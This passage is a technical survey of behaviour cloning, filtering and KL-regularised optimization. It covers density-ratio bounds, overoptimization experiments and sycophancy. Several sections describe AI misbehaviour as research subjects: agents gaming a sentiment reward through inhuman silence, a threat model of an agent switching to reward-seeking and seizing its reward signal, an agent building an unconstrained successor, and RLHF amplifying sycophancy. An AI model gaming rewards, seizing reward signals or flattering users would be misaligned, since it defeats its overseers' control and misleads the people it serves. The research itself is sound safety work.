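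"You Can't Count on Luck" proves that a policy trained to imitate attempts with a requested outcome reliably achieves that outcome only if selecting for it leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. Common benchmarks hide this problem because they are nearly deterministic. The paper's remedy, ESPER, sorts attempts into groups so that knowing the group doesn't help predict how the environment will respond. It then labels each attempt with its group's average return, so a gamble gets the same label whether or not it succeeded. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, ESPER scored 0.99 in Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. A policy asked for a high raw return scored 0.80 and 0.57.

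A strict score threshold makes the problem worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that when returns depend partly on chance, asking for a high return favours actions that occasionally score very high over actions with a high average. Russo simulated 100 options, 99 with volatile scores that average 0.5 and one with steady scores that average 0.9. Moderately high thresholds worked better than weighting attempts in proportion to their scores, but very high thresholds made the policy worse than the original.

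In the distributions he used, the steady option passes a threshold of 0.8 in 92% of cases, and a typical volatile option passes in 30%. At a threshold of 0.99, the steady option passes in only 1.5% of cases and the volatile one in 6.4%, so the filter selects against the steady option even though it is the best. Keeping the top 1% of demonstrations can likewise select for recklessness, even when the score measures exactly what the developer wants.

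Russo's guarantee also requires a fixed definition of success. Some methods instead label each attempt with whatever outcome it reached and then imitate it. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that these methods do not necessarily improve the policy, though a simple change guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

### Why a small training loss is not enough

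Even with no luck involved, training won't make the clone match its target exactly. The training loss exceeds its minimum by KL(Q||policy), which is an average over the filtered data, so mistakes in situations that are rare in those data barely affect the loss.

Suppose a model never learns to wrench stuck plates and handles them as ordinary people do. This adds only 0.0011 × ln 100 = 0.005 nats per attempt to the loss, but the success rate in use falls from 100% to 90.1%. Russo limits such a gap to √(S·ℓ/2), where ℓ is the excess loss and S is the largest ratio between how often the perfect clone meets a situation and how often the filtered data contain it. For stuck plates S is 90, so the limit is 48 percentage points, and the actual gap is 9.9. Russo's proof uses this ratio, but his main text inverts it. The inverted ratio would put the limit at 5.3 points, below the actual gap.

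Russo adds that S is 1 whenever the environment is deterministic, as in text generation. This is true only if every attempt starts from the same prompt. If the prompts vary in difficulty, the filter removes more attempts at the hard ones, just as it removes more attempts with stuck plates.

The loss also rises very little when the policy invents behaviour. If 1% of the policy's attempts include something that never occurs in the data, the excess loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, while the density ratio is infinite. If people cause an accident once in a million attempts and the policy causes it once in a thousand, the excess is about 0.001 nats. A developer would struggle to notice either increase, and no limit on the average loss can replace a limit on the density ratio.

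The policy can depart further from human behaviour if a developer then fine-tunes the clone by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for moving away from the clone. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that KL divergences don't combine like distances on a map, so KL(people||clone) and KL(fine-tuned||clone) can both be small while KL(fine-tuned||people) is large. Suppose people never take some action, the clone takes it 1% of the time but otherwise matches them, and the fine-tuned policy is identical to the clone. Then KL(people||clone) is about 0.01 nats and KL(fine-tuned||clone) is zero, but KL(fine-tuned||people) is infinite.

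Limits on maximum density ratios can be multiplied. If fine-tuning makes no behaviour more than 5 times as common as it is under the clone, and the clone makes no behaviour more than 10 times as common as it is among people, then the final policy makes no behaviour more than 50 times as common as it is among people. The clone's limit is the less reliable of the two, because training doesn't control that ratio.

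### Imitators in novel situations

The main result of Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian reasoning. The imitator starts with a weight on every computable explanation of how the demonstrators behave, and an explanation written as a program of b bits gets a weight of 2^(−b). Explanations that predict the demonstrations badly lose weight, and the imitator acts on the resulting weighted average.

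An event can be easy to describe even if it has never happened, such as the first table with exactly 50 plates. Every explanation of human behaviour has a rival that makes the same predictions until this event and predicts reward-maximising behaviour afterwards. Writing the rival takes Δ extra bits. The two have made identical predictions so far, so no demonstration can lower the rival's weight relative to the other's, and the rival keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of that weight. This holds for every explanation, so the imitator gives a total probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to a switch to reward-seeking.

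A policy that makes this switch for certain has a density ratio of at most 2^Δ relative to the imitator. Its KL divergence is therefore at most Δ bits, or 0.693Δ nats. (The printed theorem has a slightly looser limit.) The number Δ adds up the lengths of the shortest programs for four things:

- the reward
- recognising the event
- a number that combines the target reward with the probability the imitator gives to the history so far
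- searching for a policy that beats the target.

The target can be any expected reward below the best achievable one.

This limit covers all of the agent's remaining actions. If Δ is 100 bits, the limit is 69 nats in total, which averages only 0.00007 nats per action over a million actions. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

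The number of demonstrations does not appear in the limit. More data help only as they include more of the simple events, so that the simplest event yet to occur takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of that event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

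The theorem matters if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal. It shows that policies with near-maximal reward exist within the KL budget, but not that training would find one.

A limit on KL divergence can allow a rare action far more often than a limit on the density ratio. Suppose the imitator makes the switch with probability 2^(−100). By the two-outcome inequality for rare events, a policy with a KL budget of 2.303 nats can still make the switch about 3.5% of the time. If its density ratio to the imitator is instead capped at 10, it can make the switch with probability at most 10 × 2^(−100).

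Plain imitation is much less exposed, because the clone makes the switch only about as often as its weight suggests. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. Filtering human recordings once and cloning the result selects among things people did, whereas filtering the clone's own attempts also selects among its mistakes. A switch with probability 2^(−100) would take about 30 rounds of keeping the top tenth to become likely, though a batch of 10,000 attempts would almost certainly not contain one to select. More common mistakes could spread within a few rounds.

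Solomonoff induction can't run on any computer, and real networks may err in the other direction. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, cloned demonstrations of robot control with neural networks that predict a Gaussian distribution over actions. The predicted standard deviation collapsed towards zero away from the demonstrations, which made the networks overconfident there. The KL divergence between two Gaussians includes the squared gap between their means divided by twice the reference variance, so a reference standard deviation ten times smaller makes that term 100 times larger.

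A clone can be confidently wrong in situations unlike those in its data. The penalty for departing from such a clone is severe, but it pulls the new policy towards an arbitrary guess, and Rudner and colleagues found that training became slow and unstable. They fixed this by using clones that become less certain away from the data. Their result limits how widely the Bayesian theorem applies, though a confidently wrong clone is not a safe reference.

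### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on a language model, the base version of Mixtral-8x7B. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a second model rated how positive it sounded, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Mixtral also served as the reference for the KL divergence. The researchers found a fixed penalty per token hard to tune, so they designed the agent's network to enforce a limit of 10 or 20 nats on the total divergence over a 256-token episode.

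The agents learned to say nothing. An empty line from the teacher tends to produce an empty line from the student, which counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of the budget at the start to establish the silence, and continuing it then added very little divergence. It also changed from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the episode. With 10 nats, the agent only partly succeeded.

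Longer conversations with the same total budget had less divergence per token, but the 10-nat agents produced empty lines about as often as in shorter conversations, and the 20-nat agents produced them more often. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the unmodified model's transcript over the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues infer that the agents are further from real people than from Mixtral. If an agent shows some behaviour in nearly every episode at a divergence of 10 nats, the reference model must show it at least once in about 22,000 (e^10) episodes. They doubt that real teachers answer a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence even once in 22,000 conversations. The inference is plausible, but they didn't measure the human rate. It also depends on how consistently the agent behaves this way.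 If the agent did so in only half its episodes, at the same divergence, the reference model's minimum rate would drop to about one in two billion.

The experiment shows that an optimizer can push a real imitator into a simple, inhuman pattern and keep it there with little KL divergence. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, so they haven't shown that high-reward policies are simple in general. They also dropped one of the four 10-nat runs because that agent had learned to earn much less reward than the others.

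### An imitator that asks for help

Their proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator, from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It keeps a set of explanations of the person's behaviour that have enough weight to be plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. Suppose the probability of turning left is 50%, 60% and 70% under three plausible explanations, and the probability of turning right is 50%, 40% and 30%. The imitator turns left 50% of the time and right 30% of the time. In the remaining 20% of cases, it asks a person what to do.

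If the true explanation of the demonstrators is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do. Any policy's density ratio and KL divergence relative to the demonstrators are then no larger than those relative to the imitator, so a budget measured against the imitator is at least as strict as one measured against the demonstrators. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the true explanation stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ if the plausibility threshold is below δ times that explanation's initial weight.

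This closes the gap in the chain from people to clone to fine-tuned policy, but it requires the agent to stop and ask. These requests become rare over time. The agent may also be unable to do useful things that no person would do. The biggest obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently. A group of separately trained models might approximate the set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, because it could miss a relevant explanation.

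A follow-up, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), moves the pessimism from the imitator to the agent's beliefs about reward. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that they could fall as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore believes it could lose much more than it could gain by trying anything new. When its predicted value drops to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor. It also lets mentors act at random times, less and less often, so that it can learn from them.

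The agent's own optimizer provably never triggers an event before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K+C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. Each extra bit in K doubles the required L, and the upper limit on how often the agent calls a mentor for safety rises in proportion to L. The protection is therefore strongest for events that are simple to describe.

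Unlike the earlier proposal, this agent needs no KL penalty and maximises reward almost all the time. It shares the other weaknesses. Nobody can compute it exactly, nobody has tested it, and it avoids good novelties along with bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

A third option is to build caution into the reward model, as in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. In that paper, a policy trained without a KL penalty did better and also moved far from its reference policy, so a large KL divergence isn't proof of harm.

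### What to report instead of one kept fraction

A developer who publishes only q leaves out how the pass rate varies between situations, and that variation drives the clone away from its data. It is more useful to publish the pass rate p for each recognisable kind of situation and how often that kind occurs naturally. These figures give the average of ln(1/p) and the largest 1/p. Situations with no passing attempts should be included too, since the clone has nothing to copy there.

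Low pass rates are hard to measure. If 1% of attempts at a table pass, ten attempts will include no pass 90% of the time. Developers can pool similar tables, or have operators repeat each task until somebody passes. With repetition, averaging the harmonic-number estimate from best-of-n over tasks at their natural frequencies gives the average of ln(1/p) directly. Easy tables contribute 0 and stuck plates contribute 4.61 on average, so the average over all tasks is 0.461 nats. Each stuck plate takes about 100 tries.

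If some pass rates are very low, the developer can add failed attempts back to the training data. For stuck plates, training on a mixture of 10% successes and 90% failures limits the density ratio to 10. The clone then wrenches a plate in 1% of episodes instead of 10%, and its overall success rate is 91% instead of 100%.

Developers need to measure the trained policy separately, because the pass rates describe only an ideal clone. Russo suggests taking a held-out set of successful attempts, computing the chi-squared divergence between the new and old policies' choices in each situation, adding these up within each attempt, and averaging across attempts. This requires no new trials, but successful attempts contain few hard situations, so the average understates how far the policy has moved in them. For the stuck plates, the average is 0.11, which correctly gives the relative gain in success,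 but weighting situations by how often they naturally occur gives 9.9. A developer worried about hidden harm should report the 9.9.

For human demonstrations, the old policy has to be a model trained on all the recordings, because nobody can look up the probability of a person's next movement. The report should therefore label the result as a divergence from a model of people. By Cohen and colleagues' argument, the divergence from the people themselves could be far larger.

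Finally, the developer can let the clone act under natural conditions and inspect what it does, including its failures. If 3,000 independent attempts cause no harm, the harm rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. This limit holds regardless of the filter or how well the training went, provided the conditions stay the same.

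## Experiments on KL divergence and overoptimization

Selecting harder on an imperfect score can make true performance stop improving and then fall, which researchers call overoptimization. It can also make a harm that the score doesn't measure more common, even while performance keeps rising. For example, a table-clearing policy could get faster while hitting more bystanders. Nearly all the experiments measure only true performance. In them, KL divergence predicts fairly well where performance starts to fall for a given method and score, but not across methods or scores.

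### Gold and proxy rewards

Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of the labels. They then optimized language models against a proxy and tracked the gold reward.

Write d for √KL. The gain in gold reward over the starting model followed two curves:

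- best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at e times its peak distance, which is 7.4 times the KL. If both peaked at 3 nats, best-of-n would lose its whole gain by 12 nats and reinforcement learning by 22 nats.

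The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. They then tested it with n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, and report that it predicted the new results accurately. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

For a fixed method and proxy, KL is therefore a good guide to when selection starts to lower the gold reward. With the same proxy, the gold reward of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model and a 6-billion-parameter one peaked at almost the same KL. But the peak moves when the proxy changes. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a was nearly the same for every proxy and b shrank as the proxies grew, so larger proxies allowed more KL before the gold reward declined.

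Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody should use KL to compare amounts of optimization between algorithms. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and also to overoptimize. This is consistent with the optimality of exponential weighting, because most of these runs had no KL penalty. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without raising reward. A small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward.

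At a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably raise the gold reward. The penalty acted like stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

They also used the curve to estimate the benefit of retraining the proxy on fresh labels between rounds. If a and b stay the same and distances add up across rounds, splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds raises the final gold reward by b·d·ln k. Distances do add up under repeated exponential weighting of Gaussian scores, where the KL grows as k². They didn't test the prediction.

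The design measures only "true" performance, which here means the gold model's score. A harm that neither model's score reflects would not appear in the curves.

### How much selection the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, answers have independent Gaussian gold rewards with standard deviation σ, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. If people compare m pairs of answers, no policy with a KL divergence of K can gain more than

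σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pm)}).

The limit from K is the same as Mroueh's. The limit from m holds because m comparisons involve at most 2m answers and give the policy no information about the rest. On average, only 2mp of those answers suit the prompt, so the gain can't exceed the expected maximum of about 2mp Gaussian draws.

Divergence beyond roughly ln(pm) nats brings no further benefit. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore raises this limit by at most one bit, which is enough to justify halving the kept fraction once more. The best construction in the paper guarantees an increase of only half a bit per doubling.

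They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, they drew 8,192 answers, applied best-of-n and exponential weighting at many strengths, and recorded the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, a straight line in √(ln m) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak and a line in ln m explained 99.0%, too small a difference to tell which is right. For the larger proxies, √(ln m) fit better when the labels had no noise.

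These fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs. The theory also explains a plateau better than a decline. The proof uses an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Selecting harder on that proxy can never lower the expected gold reward, so a real decline must come from proxies whose scores differ from that expectation.

### Coverage and the error of the score

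Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much of the possible improvement an imperfect score lets anyone achieve. They compare the selected answers with those of a better policy, Q\*, and call the shortfall in true reward the regret. Two quantities determine it. One is ε, the root-mean-square error of the score on ordinary answers from P. The other is the coverage coefficient,

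C = E_Q\*[Q\*(x)/P(x)],

the average density ratio of the better policy. This equals 1 + χ², and for a policy that keeps the top fraction q it is 1/q. A large C means that the base model rarely produces the answers that the better policy would give.

They prove that, for C of 16 or more, every selection method has some case in which its regret is at least ¼·√C·ε. With C = 25 and ε = 0.04, that is 0.05 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. More computation can't remove this loss, because it comes from errors in the score.

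For best-of-n, with rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most a constant times

C·ln(1/ε)/n + √n·ε,

once n is large enough compared with C. The first term falls as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises because the squared error of the score is a hidden cost, so best-of-n can multiply its average by up to n. The root-mean-square error among selected answers can therefore reach √n·ε.

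This error term reaches 1, the full range of the reward, when n = 1/ε². That is n = 100 (3.6 nats) for ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000 (8.2 nats) for ε = 0.01. So the safe amount of KL depends on how accurate the score is.

Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the regret of best-of-n grows like √n·ε, up to logarithmic factors. Because n has to be large enough to find good answers and small enough to avoid errors, even the best n leaves a worst-case regret of about ε^(2/3), while the general lower bound is proportional to ε. With ε = 0.001 and the other factors ignored, the regret is 0.01 and the lower bound is 0.001.

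Best-of-n does much better if the maximum density ratio of Q\* is small. Setting n to that ratio times ln(1/ε) then gives close to the best possible regret. For example, when answers are either right or wrong, the ideal policy spreads its probability over the right answers in their original proportions. The density ratio is the same for every right answer, so the average and maximum ratios are equal.

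### The chi-squared alternative

Their proposed method, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the strict choice of the top answer with the weight

max{0, (R(x) − r)/β},

where R is the score and the threshold r makes the average weight 1. This is the rule with the highest expected score for its chi-squared divergence. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β = 0.02. The threshold is then 0.8, and the density ratio rises from 0 at the threshold to 10 at the top. The result is the same as keeping the top fifth of answers and then taking the best of two.

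To apply the rule, the algorithm draws n answers, sorts them by score and solves for the threshold. It then considers them one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight and stopping when it accepts one. This takes about 1/β draws, up to a logarithmic factor, because the weights never exceed about 1/β. Exponential weights can require e^(1/β) draws.

With β = ε/√C, the regret is at most a constant times √C·ε, which matches the lower bound. Drawing more answers can't raise the regret above this guarantee, because only β controls how strongly the rule selects. In best-of-n, by contrast, n sets both the computing budget and the strength of selection.

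The researchers tested both methods on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and the mathematics and chemistry questions of a general knowledge test (MMLU). The table shows the percentage change in accuracy for one language model, Phi-3-Mini, compared with no selection. The columns are four reward models, in order of size.

| Task and method | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama (3B) | Armo (7B) |
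|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| GSM8K, chi-squared | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| MMLU, best-of-8,192 | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MMLU, chi-squared | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MATH, best-of-8,192 | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |
| MATH, chi-squared | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |

Best-of-8,192 sampling has a KL divergence of at most 8.01 nats, whichever reward model scores the samples. On GSM8K, it lowered accuracy by 5.6% with one reward model and raised it by 13.1% with another. The chi-squared rule avoided the loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the best ones.

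Many of the gaps between the two methods are within the margin of error, which is about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points on the other tasks. The comparison also favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues picked its best β for each case but left n at 8,192. They suspect that the gaps are small because the tasks have right and wrong answers, and theory predicts that a well-chosen n is nearly optimal for such tasks.

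### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, criticise the chi-squared rule as too conservative because it penalises every departure from the base model equally, whether or not the score is likely to be wrong there. They keep best-of-n and change the score instead.

The method, called caution, trains a small network on ordinary answers from the language model to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of an answer. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers. The method multiplies the squared error by a chosen penalty strength, subtracts the result from the answer's score, and selects the answer with the highest adjusted score.

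The experiments on caution used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the OASST reward model and n up to 512. The small network was trained only on GSM8K questions, so its training data did not include the other two tasks. Each cell of the table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512, in percent.

| Score used to select | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
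| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

Without ties, best-of-512 moves the model by 5.24 nats whichever of these scores it uses, but accuracy on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, ranges from 1.7% to 22.1% depending on the score.

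The penalty alone beat the reward model on all three tasks, although it contains no information about which answers are correct. Typical answers follow the requested format more often, which may explain part of the gain, because a grading program can read them. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the requested format, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

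Accuracy on GSM8K ends 1.5 points below its peak in the paper's table, although the text describes it as rising steadily with n. The method is still a clear improvement over the reward model alone, which loses 7.7 points. It also worked across a range of settings, with accuracy at n = 512 of 80.2% when the penalty had 60% of the weight and 81.0% when it had 80%. A more powerful network reproduced the reward model's representations better but worked slightly worse as a penalty, because it also reproduced them accurately for unusual answers.

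### Filters on human data

The experiments above select among a model's own answers. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, filtered text written by people and trained new models on the remainder, which is much closer to cloning filtered demonstrations. A classifier scored web pages by their resemblance to a curated collection, and the filter discarded between 41% and 93% of pages. Every training set was 40 gigabytes, so stricter filters didn't reduce the amount of training data.

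Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell as the filter became stricter, and the strictest filter was almost never the best. It kept 6.9% of pages, so its divergence is at most ln(1/0.069), or about 2.7 nats per page. The true figure is probably well below that, because the filter randomly let some low-scoring pages through. The decline therefore began below 2.7 nats, while best-of-8,192 with a good reward model still helped at about 8 nats per answer. GPT-3's developers discarded 98.7% of their web data with a similar filter, so its divergence could be as high as 4.3 nats.

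Gao also checked what the filter was removing. The share of pages that resembled books stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of the data, then dropped sharply. Accuracy on a fiction-based task fell only at a somewhat stricter setting, so the loss was visible in the data before it showed up in the trained model. Pages that resembled medical abstracts followed a similar pattern. Of the results in these studies, this is the closest to a useful habit disappearing from the data because the score doesn't measure it.

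Other filtering studies give more reasons to doubt a universal KL threshold. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), a filter that kept 10% of web data raised average accuracy on 18 image tasks by 7.5% after a short training run. In runs more than about three and a half times as long, the unfiltered data did better, probably because a long run repeats a small dataset many times. The filter's divergence was 2.3 nats regardless of run length.

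Lee and colleagues kept the top half of a set of robot demonstrations by their own score, and the robot then placed a banana correctly in 93.3% of trials. Filtering by a rival score gave 20%, which was worse than not filtering. If that filter also kept half, both filters moved the data by one bit of KL divergence. *CUPID* (2025) similarly finds that intuitive measures of demonstration quality sometimes do worse than choosing at random, which has a divergence of zero.

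*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds that classifier-based filtering reliably improves language models, but not by bringing the data closer to the high-quality examples that define the score. In some cases, models trained on the filtered data outperformed models trained on those examples. Much of the benefit seems to come from removing bad text. If so, a mild filter may capture most of it, which would fit the early peak that Gao found.

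All of these studies measure performance on the intended tasks, so a robot that placed the banana but knocked over a glass would count as a success.

### Harms that the score doesn't measure

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study a harm separately from the score. The harm is sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a false belief the user has expressed. They start from the covariance between harm and density ratio, which also gave the chi-squared limit, and work out when it is positive. In those cases, selection makes sycophancy more common.

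Exponential weighting makes harmful answers more common exactly when the average of exp(R/β) is higher among them than among harmless answers. When the weighting is weak, this amounts to comparing average scores. Strong weighting depends mostly on the highest scores, so it can make harmful answers more common even when weak weighting makes them rarer, or vice versa.

Suppose careful attempts to clear a table take 60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Careless attempts, 0.1% of the total, average 65 seconds with a standard deviation of 20. If both are Gaussian, weighting at β = 50 seconds lowers the share of careless attempts to 0.096%, because they are slower on average. At β = 10 seconds the share rises to 0.27%, because the fastest attempts are disproportionately careless. A developer who tested only mild selection, such as β = 50 seconds, would conclude that the filter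 makes the robot safer.

Shapira and colleagues add that the effect nearly vanishes if the base model almost never shows the behaviour. This holds only when the weights are moderate. In the earlier plate-throwing example, exponential weighting raised a harm from 0.1% to 43%.

In the paper's experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and the size of the gap between agreeing and correcting answers predicted which way sycophancy moved. The paper also derives a penalty on agreement that changes the optimized policy as little as possible in KL while keeping sycophancy at or below its original rate. The penalty requires someone to measure agreement, so it can't help with a harm nobody has thought of.

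Selection on preferences may not be the main source of sycophancy in practice. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three families of open models through their training stages. On one measure, imitating selected examples raised OLMo 3's sycophancy by 8.0 percentage points, and training on preferences raised it by 2.2. The largest increase, 11.7 points, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The study compares whole training stages and doesn't vary the strength of selection, so it can't show how sycophancy changes with KL. But it suggests that imitating selected examples can make a model more sycophantic before any explicit optimization begins.

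A filter can also target the harm directly. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed text on an unwanted subject at several thresholds. Stricter filters gave a better trade-off between removing the unwanted ability and keeping the others, but they also lowered performance in all areas. When the classifier was accurate, even a small rise in its error rate made the filter much less effective.

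None of these experiments tests the worst-case limits on harm. For ideal best-of-n, it is a theorem that the rate of harm is at most n times the original rate. An experiment could still show how close real harms come to that limit, and whether a cloned policy stays below it, but the harm would have to be rare to begin with. In the GSM8K tests of caution, at least a fifth of the model's ordinary answers were wrong, so at n = 512 the limit on wrong answers is far above 100% and rules nothing out. If 1% of ordinary answers were sycophantic, best-of-10 could raise the rate to at most 9.6%, so measuring it would be informative. Carey's pinball experiment came closest to testing the limits, but its samples were too small to be conclusive.
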